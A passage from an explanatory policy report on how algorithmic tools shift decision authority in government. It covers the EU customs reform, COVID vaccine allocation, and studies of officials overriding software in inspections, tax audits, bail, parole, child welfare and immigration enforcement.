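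On 26 March 2026, Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, agreed on a reform that centralises much of the targeting. It creates an EU Customs Authority in Lille and a single data hub to replace at least 111 existing systems, according to the European Parliament's *Deal reached on Union Customs Code reform*. Parliament gave its final approval on 16 September (Eunews, 2026), and the reform is now law as Regulation 2026/2108 (EUR-Lex, *Regulation*, 2026). Most of it does not apply yet. The later dates below come from Mondaq's *EU Customs Reform*.

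| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 20 September 2026 | The regulation enters into force |
| 21 September 2027 | Most of its rules start to apply |
| 1 July 2028 | The data hub opens for e-commerce |
| 1 March 2031 | Other traders may use the hub |
| 1 March 2034 | All traders must use the hub |

The Council of the EU's *Modernising the EU customs union* estimates that the new authority will have around 250 staff. Some 5.8 billion low-value parcels entered the EU in 2025, or about 16 million a day, so staff will write and supervise the risk analysis while software does nearly all the selecting. The law calls for decisions based "primarily on automated risk analysis".

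The detailed rules are in the Council of the EU's *Position of the Council at first reading* (2026), the text that went to Parliament for final approval. Under Article 57, the EU authority analyses risks across the Union and issues "control recommendations" to national customs services. Under Article 58, the national services take the control decisions, and must give the EU authority an explanation if they do not follow a recommendation. Article 58 does not limit their reasons for refusing, whereas an American port director may refuse for only one reason.

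The preamble is stricter, as recital 50 calls for "compelling reasons", in line with a principle of "comply or explain". Recitals guide the interpretation of EU law but are not binding by themselves. A lot therefore depends on the framework for these explanations, which the Commission has to adopt subject to a vote by a committee of national representatives. National services will keep plenty of discretion if the framework allows them to cite a lack of available inspectors, but the European rule will end up close to the American one if only a few reasons are permitted. The authority must also limit the number of recommendations when a customs office lacks the resources to follow them, which should remove the most common honest reason for refusing.

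National services have less room to depart from the criteria behind the recommendations than from the recommendations themselves. The Commission may set common risk criteria, including the indicators used to select goods, the type of inspection and how long it applies, and national services must follow them in their inspections. Member states vote on these criteria in committee, but in an emergency the Commission can make them apply immediately. A national service that considers an indicator useless can decline the recommendations based on it, provided it explains why each time, but it needs the support of the Commission or enough other governments to remove the indicator.

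The reform still lets countries inspect more, because Article 63 allows customs authorities to carry out any checks they consider necessary, including random ones. A Belgian officer told Lenjou that "Europe" no longer allowed officers to choose goods themselves. But the new code gives that freedom to the national authority, which can pass it down to its officers or keep it at headquarters. Much of what frontline officers experience as EU control may therefore come from the Belgian head office in Brussels.

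If customs does not select a consignment for inspection within a period set by the Commission, the law treats it as released without an official having to decide. A country that wanted to look more closely at goods the central analysis had not flagged would have to act before the period ended, using its own analysts and its own grounds for suspicion. The most trusted companies will be able to release their own goods.

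National customs services may have fewer analysts after the EU reform. The European Commission expects the reform to reduce the staff that member states need for risk management and IT, though it does not oblige them to cut posts. The Council of the EU says national services will continue to do their own risk analysis, tailored to national needs. That analysis would give them grounds for using their right to refuse, whereas a service that has let its analysts go will, much like the overworked superior in Aghion and Tirole's model, keep the right but have little basis for using it.

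The data hub could also make it harder for a country to act independently. The Commission will build and run the hub and may hand it over to the new authority. Using a different system for some function is a much bigger step than refusing to open a container, and a member state needs the Commission's permission to do it. The Commission may agree only in exceptional circumstances and for a limited time.

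Nobody can have measured the reform's effect on national authority yet, because the EU customs authority is not due to start operating until 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches customs overhaul with new data hub and single entry point*. The Commission may carry out the new authority's risk management tasks until mid-2028. But the law will produce unusually good data for measuring the effect, because the hub has to record every recommendation, decision and inspection result, including those from random checks. Researchers could compare the results of random and recommended inspections, and see whether countries that refuse recommendations more often also catch less.

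The European Commission's performance indicators include the number of control recommendations as a sign that countries are acting uniformly, alongside the number of inspections and their results. The number of recommendations is a weak sign of uniformity because it could rise even if every port ignored them.

### Vaccine doses by formula

A port can refuse to carry out an inspection because refusing means it has one less job to do. When a central office distributes scarce supplies, a local office that dislikes its share can only ask for more, and any increase leaves less for someone else.

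The United States distributed its first COVID-19 vaccines in this way. From December 2020, federal officials used a platform called Tiberius to work out how many doses each state could order. Palantir, which also supplies ELITE, built the platform. Under the formula, a state with 3 percent of the country's adults got about 3 percent of the doses available to the states. The formula did not account for how fast the virus was spreading or how many doses a state still had in its freezers.

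States decided which hospitals, pharmacies and clinics received doses from their shares, and who could have them first. A federal advisory committee recommended an order of priority, but governors did not have to follow it. Florida and Texas offered vaccines to everyone over 65 sooner than the committee advised. State planners could use or ignore the data Tiberius gave them on where priority groups lived.

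The first big dispute was over how many doses there were to divide. In mid-December 2020, several governors learned that their next deliveries would be much smaller than planned. Jay Inslee of Washington said that his state's would fall by 40 percent. General Gustave Perna, who ran distribution, apologised and took the blame for giving states forecasts that included doses not yet ready for release. The formula had not changed. Governors could easily have checked its arithmetic, but they had no way to check the federal supply estimate that went into it.

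Later disputes concerned the formula itself. In January 2021 the health secretary, Alex Azar, announced that states would soon get more doses if they vaccinated quickly and had many older residents. The change was due to take effect after Azar left office, and the Biden administration kept dividing doses by population. That April, when Michigan had the worst outbreak in the country, its governor, Gretchen Whitmer, asked for extra doses. The White House refused but offered help with testing and with using the doses the state already had.

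Both sides had reasonable arguments. Extra doses might have saved lives in Michigan, but a vaccine takes weeks to work, and the next outbreak could have been in a state that had just given up its share. The decision was political, and elected leaders argued about it in public, which was easier because the formula fit in one sentence. The few federal officials who could change the formula or decline to had authority over how doses were divided between states. Palantir did not, since a spreadsheet would have given the same answer as its software.

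Tiberius may have had more influence within states, where planners could choose where to send doses and could use its maps to decide. That influence cannot be measured from the federal allocations. It would require a record of where planners intended to send doses before they saw the maps.

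## How often officials override, and how well they do

State planners could ignore Tiberius's maps, and officials elsewhere often ignore software recommendations. Restaurant inspectors in one American city skipped more than 70 percent of the restaurants that only an algorithm had picked. Bail judges in another rejected more than half of a tool's recommendations to detain. If officials generally lost authority to the software they use, these figures should be much lower. It is harder to establish whether the overrides led to better decisions, and the answer varies widely between agencies.

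### Restaurant inspections in an American city

In *Decision authority and the returns to algorithms*, Kim, Glaeser and colleagues (2024) study a pilot in a city inspections department. Inspectors had to visit every restaurant at least twice a year but reached only 40 percent of them, so their choice of restaurants mattered. For eight weeks in early 2016, the city tried two algorithms. One ranked restaurants by their average number of past violations. The other, a random forest, combined the predictions of many decision trees and also used reviews and other data from the website Yelp.

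Inspectors first ranked the restaurants they intended to visit. The city then shuffled the top picks from all three lists together and asked inspectors to visit them in that order. It told them that its data team had supplied the additions but did not mention algorithms, so a dislike of algorithms probably does not explain how they responded.

The algorithms were much better at finding violations. An earlier draft of *Decision Authority and the Returns to Algorithms*, by Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues, counts a minor defect as one point and a risk of food-borne illness as five. Restaurants that only the inspectors had picked averaged 6.8 points, and the algorithms' picks averaged about 5 points more. The simple average did about as well as the random forest, although the sample was too small to rule out a sizeable difference.

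Inspectors visited 58 percent of the restaurants that only they had ranked in their top 20, but 27 to 29 percent of those that only one of the algorithms had ranked there. They made about 170 visits to their own picks and 57 to the algorithms' picks. If they had used the same 227 visits to cover all 205 of the algorithms' picks first, they would have found about 40 percent more violation points, assuming the restaurants they skipped were as bad as the ones they saw.

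The inspectors may have skipped restaurants that they knew were cleaner, but nobody inspected those restaurants to find out. The inspectors did not favour the restaurants that the algorithms ranked highest, which suggests that they were not picking the worst cases from the algorithms' lists. But they could have been relying on knowledge that the rankings did not reflect.

The inspectors might also have had other aims. When the city asked, they most often said that the recommendations ignored travel distance. Yet a restaurant the algorithm had recommended was often closer than the one they drove to next. Glaeser and colleagues also found little sign that inspectors were focusing on overdue visits, more serious violations or busier restaurants. The restaurants inspectors chose themselves did tend to be older, and people involved in the pilot said inspectors associated age, seafood and low prices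 with violations. The published version is slightly more favorable to the inspectors. It concludes that they overrode the recommendations partly to serve other objectives, but without improving outcomes.

The override rate was above 70 percent, but the software still had some influence on where inspectors went. About a fifth of the 280 inspections in the main analysis were at restaurants that only an algorithm had ranked highly, and inspectors would probably not have made most of these visits otherwise.

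Kim and colleagues also interviewed 55 inspection departments, all of which gave inspectors considerable authority over what to inspect. In the draft, which covers the first 29 departments, managers mostly defended this by citing inspectors' knowledge. One said an inspector would know to visit restaurants near a baseball stadium before the season started. This is plausible, though an algorithm could learn it too. In one department that provided recommendations, 39 percent of the 36 inspectors never used them.

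### Tax audits in Senegal

In a larger test by Senegal's tax administration, officials chose audits better than an algorithm did. *Algorithms and Bureaucrats* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2025) reports that inspectors chose half of the annual audit programme and a risk-scoring algorithm chose the other half. Officials were 17 percentage points less likely to carry out the algorithm's audits than those the inspectors chose. The algorithm's selections also detected 47 percent less evasion, were less cost-effective and did not reduce corruption.

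The 47 percent figure should be treated with caution, because an earlier abstract of the same World Bank paper, by Bachas and colleagues, put the shortfall at 89 percent. The revised abstract gives no reason for the change. A few very large audits can shift an average like this substantially, as can counting unfinished audits as having found nothing, but there is no public evidence that either explains the revision. The lower figure also appears in *Reproducibility package for Algorithms And Bureaucrats* (Brockmeyer, Bachas and colleagues, 2026). A World Bank team has confirmed that the code reproduces the paper's results, which makes a calculation error unlikely but does not test the researchers' choices of method.

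Still earlier versions found no such shortfall. *How to Target Enforcement at Scale?* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2022) reported equivalent evasion rates among firms chosen by the algorithm and by inspectors, with inspectors choosing larger firms. In 2024, Brockmeyer still described the amounts detected as similar, and said the algorithm's audits were faster and needed fewer staff. The finding that officials carried out fewer of the algorithm's audits has changed much less since then.

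That finding also complicates the comparison, because the inspectors who competed with the algorithm belonged to the administration that had to carry out the audits it chose. Suppose officials complete 60 of every 100 audits that inspectors choose and 43 of every 100 that the algorithm chooses. If they find the same amount per completed audit in both groups, they will find 28 percent less in total in the algorithm's half of the programme. If the 47 percent figure counts uncompleted audits as zero, the lower completion rate could account for more than half of the shortfall.

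Officials may have had good reasons to leave those audits undone, such as knowing that a firm had closed or kept no usable records. According to Brockmeyer's abstract, observable differences between the two sets of firms cannot explain the lower completion rate, so the remaining explanations are local knowledge, reluctance, or both. Bachas and colleagues attribute the overall result to the inspectors' expertise, the complexity of the task and the limits of the data. They also calculate that a machine-learning algorithm would have increased detected evasion only moderately. On this evidence, the inspectors' authority over audits was useful, but it is unclear by how much.

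### Property values in Senegal

The results of another experiment in Senegal strongly favoured the algorithm. *Discretion versus algorithms* (Knebelmann, Pouliquen and Sarr, 2026) studied how the tax administration valued property in Dakar between 2021 and 2023. Sarr also worked on the audit study. In 47 randomly chosen neighbourhoods, officials valued each property by their own judgement. In another 47, an algorithm calculated the value from satellite images and from characteristics that officials recorded on site. The researchers also calculated values for these properties with another algorithm that used no information from officials.

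The researchers compared the results with professional valuations of 2,289 properties. Compared with officials' judgement, the algorithm that used officials' records reduced the average error by 45 percent, and the one that didn't use them reduced it by 56 percent. Even this limited role for officials made the valuations worse, because they sometimes recorded a property's characteristics wrongly.

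Officials' errors also favoured the rich. Their valuations implied a tax rate of 3.8 percent for the cheapest fifth of properties and 1.7 percent for the most expensive fifth, for which the tax code implied 8.6 percent. The algorithm that used no records from officials raised the rate for the most expensive fifth to 6.6 percent.

Officials' undervaluation of expensive properties appears to come from limited knowledge rather than bribes from their owners. The researchers showed officials photographs of properties and asked for valuations that would not affect anyone's tax, and the officials undervalued expensive properties just as they had in the field. They also valued the same property 31 percent lower when the researchers described its owner as retired.

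The officials' judgement was still useful for the cheapest properties, which they were less likely than the algorithm to overvalue. Professional valuers supplied both the benchmark and the 4,916 values used to calibrate the algorithms, which could have favoured the algorithms. Knebelmann and colleagues tested for this on properties outside the calibration sample, and by recalibrating with values from their own surveys. The algorithms were less accurate with the survey values but still beat the officials.

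The two experiments' different results may reflect what the officials and the algorithms' designers had to work with. In the audit experiment, the inspectors were highly skilled, while the algorithm's designers had no measure of actual evasion to calibrate it against and relied on a standard risk score. In the property experiment, the officials knew little about prices, and the algorithm was trained on thousands of professional valuations. The research centre IGC describes a similar problem with training data in an Indian state, where machine learning accurately identified ghost firms but did not necessarily lead to more enforcement. The models were trained on proxies that did not always correspond to violations the authorities could act on.

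The property experiment replaced officials' judgement with a calculation, so it did not test overrides. An administration that let officials adjust the algorithm's values might get better results for cheap houses and worse ones for mansions.

### Bail judges who override

Judges' overrides are harder to evaluate than property valuations, because nobody learns whether a detained person would have returned to court.

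*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* avoids this problem and finds that 90 percent of judges override badly. The study covers 37,855 cases and 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city from October 2016 to March 2020. The city's tool recommended detention for the roughly 16 percent of defendants with the highest score for new criminal activity. Judges rejected 54 percent of the detention recommendations and 12 percent of the release recommendations, or 18 percent overall.

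The researchers compare each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, so that lenient judges do not look worse just because they release more defendants. Suppose a judge releases 80 of every 100 defendants, and 17 percent of those released miss court or get arrested again. The algorithm would release the 80 with the lowest risk scores. The judge detained some of those 80, so the researchers cannot observe whether those defendants would have missed court or been arrested again.

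But the court assigns judges to cases roughly at random within each shift, so judges see similar defendants. Suppose that among judges who released 90 percent of the low-scoring group, 15 percent of those released committed misconduct, while among judges who released 95 percent, 14.5 percent did. Extending this trend to a release rate of 100 percent gives a misconduct rate of 14 percent for the whole group. The judge in the example therefore did three percentage points worse than the algorithm would have.

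In the real data, misconduct was on average 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been if the algorithm had chosen the same number of people to release. An estimated 69 percent of judges did worse than they would have by picking people at random. This estimate is much less certain than the 90 percent figure, with a standard error of 14 points compared with 6.

Extending a line beyond the data is always risky, but the extension here is short because many judges released nearly everyone with a low score. In a more cautious version, the researchers extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge and calculated best and worst cases for the remaining defendants. At least 87 percent of judges still did worse than the algorithm.

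The researchers found similar results when they counted only new violent crimes, and when they weighted offences by their cost to society. These checks allow for the possibility that the judges cared about something other than total misconduct, such as preventing violence. The researchers also note that the law allowed judges to consider only the risk of misconduct. Among defendants with the same potential for misconduct, however, about a third of the judges produced smaller racial disparities in release than the algorithm would have, which many people would value.

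The result may not apply to courts that hold fuller hearings. The judges studied usually decided from a written report before the hearing. Hearings generally lasted less than five minutes, and prosecutors almost never attended. A judge who questions defendants and hears from their lawyers has more chance to learn something the tool has missed, but also more chance of being misled by a good or bad impression.

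The 10 percent of judges who outperformed the algorithm overrode it about as often as the other judges did, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. An agency therefore cannot tell better judges from worse ones by counting overrides. The better judges seem to have made better use of information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the worse judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race. The worse judges also became more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing the case of another defendant who had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release.

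Experience did not predict which judges did well, but former police officers were less likely to be among the better ones. The differences persisted over time, so they were not just luck. Green (2022) had criticised reliance on human oversight in general in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, and these results support that criticism for most of this city's judges.

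### Overrides that may have helped

Parole officers in Georgia appear at first to have done better. The state's tool scored people from 1 to 10 and recommended standard supervision up to 5, high supervision from 6 to 8, and specialised supervision above that. Assamidanov and Powell (2023), in *Striking a Balance*, examined 8,352 cases from 2013 to 2015 with scores near these boundaries. Officers overrode the recommendation in 2,195 of them (26 percent), choosing stricter supervision 1,254 times and lighter supervision 941 times. Stricter overrides reduced reoffending, and lighter ones had no significant effect.

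The drop in reoffending may be due to closer supervision alone, rather than officers' skill at spotting people whom the tool underrated. If closer supervision reduces reoffending for anyone, officers could have achieved the same drop by moving people up at random. The result for lighter overrides is better evidence of skill. If supervision works, reducing it should increase reoffending unless officers picked people who did not need it. The study found no significant effect, though there might have been one it did not detect. The causal claims also depend on random assignment of officers to parolees, and the paper does not make clear how that happened.

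The officers may have been trying to prevent violent crime in particular, rather than reoffending in general. People they moved to stricter supervision had more convictions for violence and had served longer sentences than people for whom they followed the tool, but had fewer drug arrests. The study counts any new arrest within three years, so preventing a murder counts the same as preventing a shoplifting offence.

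The clearest evidence of officials catching a tool's mistakes comes from child welfare. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who take reports of child abuse and neglect see a risk score from 1 to 20 and decide whether the county should investigate. A technical fault caused the tool to show some wrong scores, which De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) compared with the scores it should have shown in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*. Staff were less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

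Nobody had told the staff which scores were wrong, so they must have noticed that some did not fit what else they knew. They had the caller's account of what was happening to the child and could look up the family's history. The fault makes this a better test of human checking than most, because it created errors unrelated to the difficulty of the case. The test is less informative about errors that staff and software share, such as a bias against poor families that both have learned from the same records.

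*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng et al., 2022) found that investigation rates for Black and white children differed by 9 percentage points when staff made the decisions, and would have differed by 20 points if the county had always followed the algorithm. The results on accuracy were more mixed.

### Override rates compared

Officials using two European systems rarely changed what the software proposed. Spain's interior ministry introduced VioGén in 2007 to help police assess the danger to women who report violence by a partner or former partner. Officers complete a questionnaire, the software proposes a risk level, and the level determines how much protection the police provide. Officers could raise the level but not lower it. Catanzaro (2020), writing for the research group AlgorithmWatch, cites a 2014 study in which officers kept the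 proposed level 95 percent of the time.

The New York Times reported in 2024 that a judicial review had examined the killings of 98 women whom VioGén had assessed, and that the tool had rated 55 of them at negligible or low risk. Most women in the system receive low ratings, so some killings in that group would be likely even with a good tool. Still, officers might have saved some of these women by raising their risk level.

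In 2014, Poland began using a computer-based interview to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could get. *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (Niklas, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Szymielewicz, 2015) found that job centre clerks changed the computer's choice in 0.58 percent of cases. Clerks could also influence the profile earlier, through how they asked questions or recorded answers, which would not count as an override.

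The table compares these systems with the others. The Allegheny figure comes from a 2022 Associated Press report, and the Kentucky figure comes from Albright.

| Officials | How often they departed from the software | Dates and status |
|---|---|---|
| Polish job centre clerks | 0.6% of profiles | Introduced 2014, abolished 2019 |
| Spanish police (VioGén) | 5% of risk levels, upwards only | 2014 study; new version since 2025 |
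| Mid-Atlantic bail judges | 18% overall; 54% of "detain", 12% of "release" | 2016–2020; use stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic |
| ICE officers | 22% | 2012–2013; ICE has since revised the tool many times |
| Georgia parole officers | 26% of cases near a boundary | Records from 2013–2015 |
| Allegheny child-welfare staff | About a third | First years after the 2016 launch; still in use in 2023 |
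| Kentucky bail judges | About half of recommendations not to require money | 2011–2013; the state then adopted a different score |
| City restaurant inspectors | 71–73% of restaurants picked only by an algorithm | Eight-week pilot in 2016 |

These percentages measure somewhat different things. The Georgia figure covers only cases near a boundary, where disagreement is probably most common. VioGén's figure leaves out officers who thought the level was too high, because they could not lower it in the system. The inspectors' figure includes restaurants they might have visited with more time, and they also skipped 42 percent of their own picks. But no plausible adjustment would bring the Polish clerks' figure close to the judges'.

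### What explains the differences

Independence is one possible explanation. American judges do not need a superior's approval for a bail decision, whereas Polish clerks said they left profiles unchanged partly because they feared their supervisors. But the city's inspectors mostly did not work down the list, even though their boss had asked them to. ICE officers, who work in a strict hierarchy, rejected well over half of the tool's recommendations to release. Hierarchy seems to reduce overrides mainly when superiors want staff to follow the software and are likely to notice if they do not.

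Private information, meaning facts that the official has and the software lacks, does little to explain how often officials override. Polish clerks met unemployed people in person and could have learned much that the questionnaire missed, yet they hardly ever changed the profile. The low-performing bail judges overrode as often as the high-performing ones. Private information explains much better whether overrides help. Allegheny's staff had plenty of it, Senegal's audit inspectors probably did too, and both groups seem to have used it well.

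An official who has to carry out a recommendation can reject it by doing nothing. Inspectors in Senegal could leave an audit unstarted without having to argue that the algorithm had picked the wrong firm. The IGC names implementation as the main bottleneck there. Judges and ICE officers had to record a decision in every case and still overrode often, so control over execution makes overriding easier but is not necessary for it.

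A heavy workload can raise or lower the override rate. Polish clerks could finish a case most quickly by accepting the computer's profile, and they cited lack of time as a reason for doing so. Restaurant inspectors who accepted a recommendation had another inspection to do. The city's lists assigned 1,042 restaurants during the pilot, and inspectors reached 361, so they would have skipped most of the restaurants on any list. Aghion and Tirole's model predicts that overworked officials will approve more proposals, but in that model approval takes no effort. A busier office may well follow the software less when following it creates work.

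The mid-Atlantic judges were four and a half times as likely to reject "detain" as "release", the reverse of the pattern at ICE. A simple explanation is that officials override mostly when the software recommends something other than the outcome they already favour, which for most of these judges' defendants was release. The four factors above don't explain the difference. Officials had the same independence, workload and control over execution whichever recommendation they saw. Their information differed from case to case, but hardly enough to make judges and immigration officers lean in opposite directions.

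## Elected officials, suppliers and rules written into software

The people who decide what the software predicts, which records it uses and what thresholds it applies affect every case, while an official who overrides a recommendation changes the outcome of only one. Kentucky's legislature made some of these choices itself, in public. More often an agency or its supplier makes them, and elected officials may not know there was a choice to make.

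### Policy choices inside a scoring system

The first choice is what the tool should predict. A tax office might have to choose between auditing a shop with a 50 percent chance of having evaded $1,000 and a company with a 10 percent chance of having evaded $20,000. A tool that predicts whether a taxpayer has cheated ranks the shop first, while one that predicts how much money is missing ranks the company first, because the expected amount is $2,000 for the company and $500 for the shop. Both tools can be perfectly accurate, so choosing between them means deciding whether the office should go after common cheating or lost revenue, which ministers and parliaments regularly argue about.

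The choice of data affects whom the software can find. EFF reports that ELITE, ICE's map of potential deportation targets, receives addresses from the federal health department, including from Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes. Someone whose address is in those records becomes easier to find than someone with private insurance. Whether immigration officers should use health records is a political question, and whoever chooses the data settles it before the software ranks anyone.

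Designers also have to decide how harmful each kind of mistake is, and that decision sets the threshold for investigating a claim. Suppose a model estimates the probability p that a benefit claim contains a serious error. If M is the harm of missing a bad claim and H is the harm of investigating an honest claimant, an investigation is worthwhile when pM is greater than (1 − p)H, so the threshold for p is H/(H + M). The threshold is 20 percent if the designers treat a missed bad claim as four times as harmful as a needless investigation, and 10 percent if they treat it as nine times as harmful.

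| Estimated chance of a serious error | Claimants | Bad claims among them |
|---|---|---|
| 20% or more | 1,000 | 300 |
| 10% to just under 20% | 1,000 | 140 |
| Under 10% | 18,000 | 360 |

Changing the four to a nine raises the number of people flagged from 1,000 to 2,000. Investigators can find 440 bad claims instead of 300, but they also investigate 1,560 honest people instead of 700. The city council has not voted on this change, and the published rules remain the same.

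Agencies made such choices before they had software, and a minister could always tell investigators to be stricter. But a written instruction to hundreds of staff is hard to keep secret, and hiring more investigators shows up in a budget. A lower threshold for flagging cases would normally attract attention too, because somebody has to do the extra investigations. The change is easiest to miss when a flag only triggers a letter asking people to prove their case, because those people then do most of the extra work.

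### How far discretion has moved to designers

Bovens and Zouridis expected choices like these to replace the discretion of frontline officials in large agencies. Reviews of the research have found limited support for this prediction. In the master's thesis *Street-Level Bureaucratic Responses to Government Technology*, Luo (2024) concludes that the move to system-level bureaucracy "remains largely theoretical, with limited empirical support". Luo thinks large agencies that process many cases can make the change more easily, while organisations that depend on human judgement may never complete it. Employing data specialists is weak evidence that an agency has changed, because their role depends on the kind of organisation they work in.

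*Automated Decision-Making and the Transformation of Bureaucratic Discretion*, a later review by Putri and Syahrina, covers 21 empirical studies published between 2020 and 2025. They classify employment services as the only sector that has reached the system level. They find that officials still decide in welfare, policing, the courts and general administration, though often through software that narrows their choices. In policing, officials' discretion hardly changed.

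The comparison between sectors is shaky, because 13 of the 21 studies concern welfare and only one each concerns policing and the courts. Employment services also differ from one another. Portuguese job counsellors kept a lot of discretion, partly because their tool relied on data from 2009 and 2010.

In an American child welfare system, 80 percent of practitioners said the algorithm contradicted their expertise, and some caseworkers manipulated the scores they entered to raise payments for foster care. The caseworkers had lost discretion over the calculation and recovered some of it through data entry, much as the housing staff Lipsky described got around a rule by mislaying files. In a Dutch court, paralegals who prepared cases correctly identified the judge's decision 67 percent of the time without software and 48 percent of the time with it. The judges still made the decisions, but the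 software had influenced the paralegals' preparation, apparently for the worse.

These results count against the idea that software moves discretion to designers in every setting. They fit Bovens and Zouridis's original, narrower claim, since sorting unemployed people into categories is fairly close to the routine work the two scholars had in mind.

When front-line staff lose discretion, elected officials may gain or lose it. The law governing Estonia's unemployment insurance fund is so strict that it leaves nothing to interpret when a claim arrives, which means the legislature has already exercised the discretion. Poland's system for profiling unemployed people introduced criteria that were absent from the legislation, including people's motives for registering and their willingness to commute long distances. Putri and Syahrina put both countries in the same category, although only the Estonian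 parliament decided what the software would do.

### Buying software as making policy

Many agencies buy their systems, and the law treats a purchase very differently from a new rule. Deirdre Mulligan and Kenneth Bamberger (2019) argue in *Procurement as Policy* that American agencies can therefore make policy without noticing. Building a machine-learning system requires decisions about goals, values and acceptable risk. Once the system replaces case-by-case judgement, those decisions work like rules, and they can change as the system adapts to new data. But procurement procedures are designed for buying products and do not require the agency to consult the public about the design or record its reasons for accepting it, so the vendor's developers end up making the decisions.

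Mulligan and Bamberger's remedy comes from administrative law. American courts can strike down an agency's action as "arbitrary and capricious" if the agency did not reach it through reasoning. They argue that a design choice with the effect of a policy should meet the same standard, so the agency needs enough expertise to understand the choice and must make it visible to the public. They also want "contestable design", software that exposes its value-laden settings and lets people revise them.

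An agency can skip public deliberation without a vendor's help, as ICE did in 2017 when it chose to remove "release" from its detention tool. One could object that buying software is therefore not the real problem. This objection has limited force because the remedy depends on a choice's effect and would also cover software that an agency built itself.

A more serious difficulty is that public consultation is slow. ICE revised its detention algorithm several times a year, and if every revision needed a consultation, agencies would leave known mistakes in place for months. They could reserve consultation for changes with large effects, such as a new threshold that doubles the number of people flagged, and let staff fix a faulty address field immediately. To tell which changes have large effects, an agency would have to run each new version on old cases before releasing it and count how many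 recommendations changed. This is difficult unless the contract gives the agency a test copy of the software.

Publishing a description of the software is of limited help. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (De Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) examines Avola, a program that Dutch caseworkers use when assessing eligibility for welfare. A contractor built it for a municipality that appears in the paper under a pseudonym. Legal experts check how the program translates the law, and a municipal employee manages its development. The municipality's public algorithm register lists the datasets, the articles of law and the caseworker's role, which is far more than ICE has published about its tools.

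Even so, when eight people from the municipality, ombudsmen's offices and civil society groups mapped the system together, they helped identify hazards that the register alone did not reveal, including wrongful denial of benefits and people's inability to contest a decision. The group was small, and the hazards are possibilities, not recorded harms. But a councillor who relied on the register would not have known to ask about them. The contractor has since become part of another company, which is a good reason for a council to insist on keeping its own record of why each rule was coded as it was.

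### Who can inspect and change ImmigrationOS

In 2025 ICE gave Palantir a contract to build ImmigrationOS, a platform that combines immigration files, criminal records and commercial data to help the agency prioritise people for deportation. Jacobs writes in *The US just got an AI layer for immigration* that the platform's algorithms match identities across incomplete records, look for unusual immigration histories and rank leads for field officers. These leads range from people who overstayed a visa to violent offenders.

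ICE has not published how the ranking works. One possible formula would multiply a seriousness score by the chance of finding the person at a known address. Someone who overstayed a visa, with a seriousness of 2 and a 90 percent chance of being found, would score 1.8. Someone with a violent conviction, a seriousness of 5 and a 30 percent chance of being found would score 1.5, so ICE would send officers after the overstayer first. Raising the seriousness of the conviction to 7 would reverse the order. A president who had promised to deport violent criminals first, and voters who had believed the promise, would want to know which seriousness scores ICE was using.

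A field officer can check a lead on the list but cannot compare it with leads ranked too low to appear. ICE's managers can presumably see the ranking weights. Congress and the department's inspector general can demand them, and outsiders can sue for them. Jacobs reports that civil rights researchers find the error rates too opaque, and that mistakes tend to affect people with common names or a lot of data about them.

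It is less clear who can change the ranking. Palantir has long said that its customers decide how to use its software. If ICE staff can edit the weights themselves, Palantir has little authority over whom officers arrest, and the main concern is whether anyone above ICE reviews the edits. If only Palantir's engineers can make changes, ICE depends on them to explain what each change does. ICE awarded the work without open competition because it said no other firm could deliver in time, and Palantir had already supplied ICE's investigative case management system for about a decade. This suggests that ICE would find Palantir hard to replace, but it does not necessarily mean that Palantir chooses the targets.

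ImmigrationOS could also affect judges. ICE is configuring it to alert agents when relevant data lies behind a privacy rule and to recommend a type of court order that could obtain it. AI tools can often draft in under an hour the subpoena and warrant paperwork that used to take investigators days. If requests multiply and the number of judges stays the same, judges will have less time to examine each request. In Aghion and Tirole's model, that would transfer real authority to the people who prepare the requests.

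### Border Patrol's tips to local police

A federal agency can also influence officers who work for someone else. American sheriffs are mostly elected, and city police chiefs answer to elected mayors or councils. Tau and Burke (2025), in *Border Patrol monitoring drivers and detaining those with ‘suspicious’ travel patterns*, describe how federal agents get these forces to stop drivers. Cameras, many of them hidden in traffic barrels, record number plates. An algorithm flags vehicles that took an unusual route, and an agent may then ask local police to pull one over. The Border Patrol itself chose the criteria for suspicion, which have included using back roads, driving a rental car and making a short trip to the border region.

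In February 2025, an officer in Kingsville, Texas, stopped a delivery driver for driving 50 mph in a 45 mph zone. The Border Patrol had requested the stop. A search found no contraband, but the officer arrested the driver because he was carrying thousands of dollars in cash. The driver's supervisor said the money came from customers. Prosecutors never charged the driver and dropped their attempt to seize the money. His employer estimated the legal costs at $20,000.

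The agency's Predictive Intelligence Targeting Teams also analyse people's financial activity, according to 404 Media's *A Secretive DHS ‘Predictive Policing’ Unit is Analyzing Americans’ Financial Habits*. In Montana, officers acting on a tip from one team stopped a man, ostensibly because something obscured his number plate. They found cannabis and charged him with driving under the influence. The man had not been suspected of any specific crime beforehand, the journalist Joseph Cox told NPR in WVIA's *A look at the secretive unit inside Department of Homeland Security* (2026).

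Documents show that the stops in these cases followed federal tips, so there is little doubt that the tips influenced the officers. The officers still had formal authority, because they could have ignored the tip. They needed a traffic offence to justify the stop, but that is a weak constraint, since a Texas deputy testified in another case that "there's thousands of things you can stop a vehicle for". Nobody has published how often local officers decline a tip.

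Secrecy makes it hard for voters to hold a sheriff responsible for such stops, because the official reason is speeding or a dirty number plate. The Border Patrol's parent agency, CBP, told cities and counties in Arizona and Texas to withhold records about the programme from reporters. CBP refuses to discuss its "targeting criteria" on security grounds, according to The New Republic's *Secret DHS Unit Pulling People Over Based on Their Financial Data*. Smugglers who knew the criteria would change their routes, but the agency could publish how many tips it sends and how many lead to a seizure without telling them much.

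Those figures would also show whether the tips are reliable. One former agent told Tau and Burke that he found contraband 85 percent of the time once he had learned which patterns to look for. Another former official knew of no successful seizures based solely on plate patterns. The Texas deputy searched a businessman's car for over an hour, found nothing, and said this happened "nine times out of 10".

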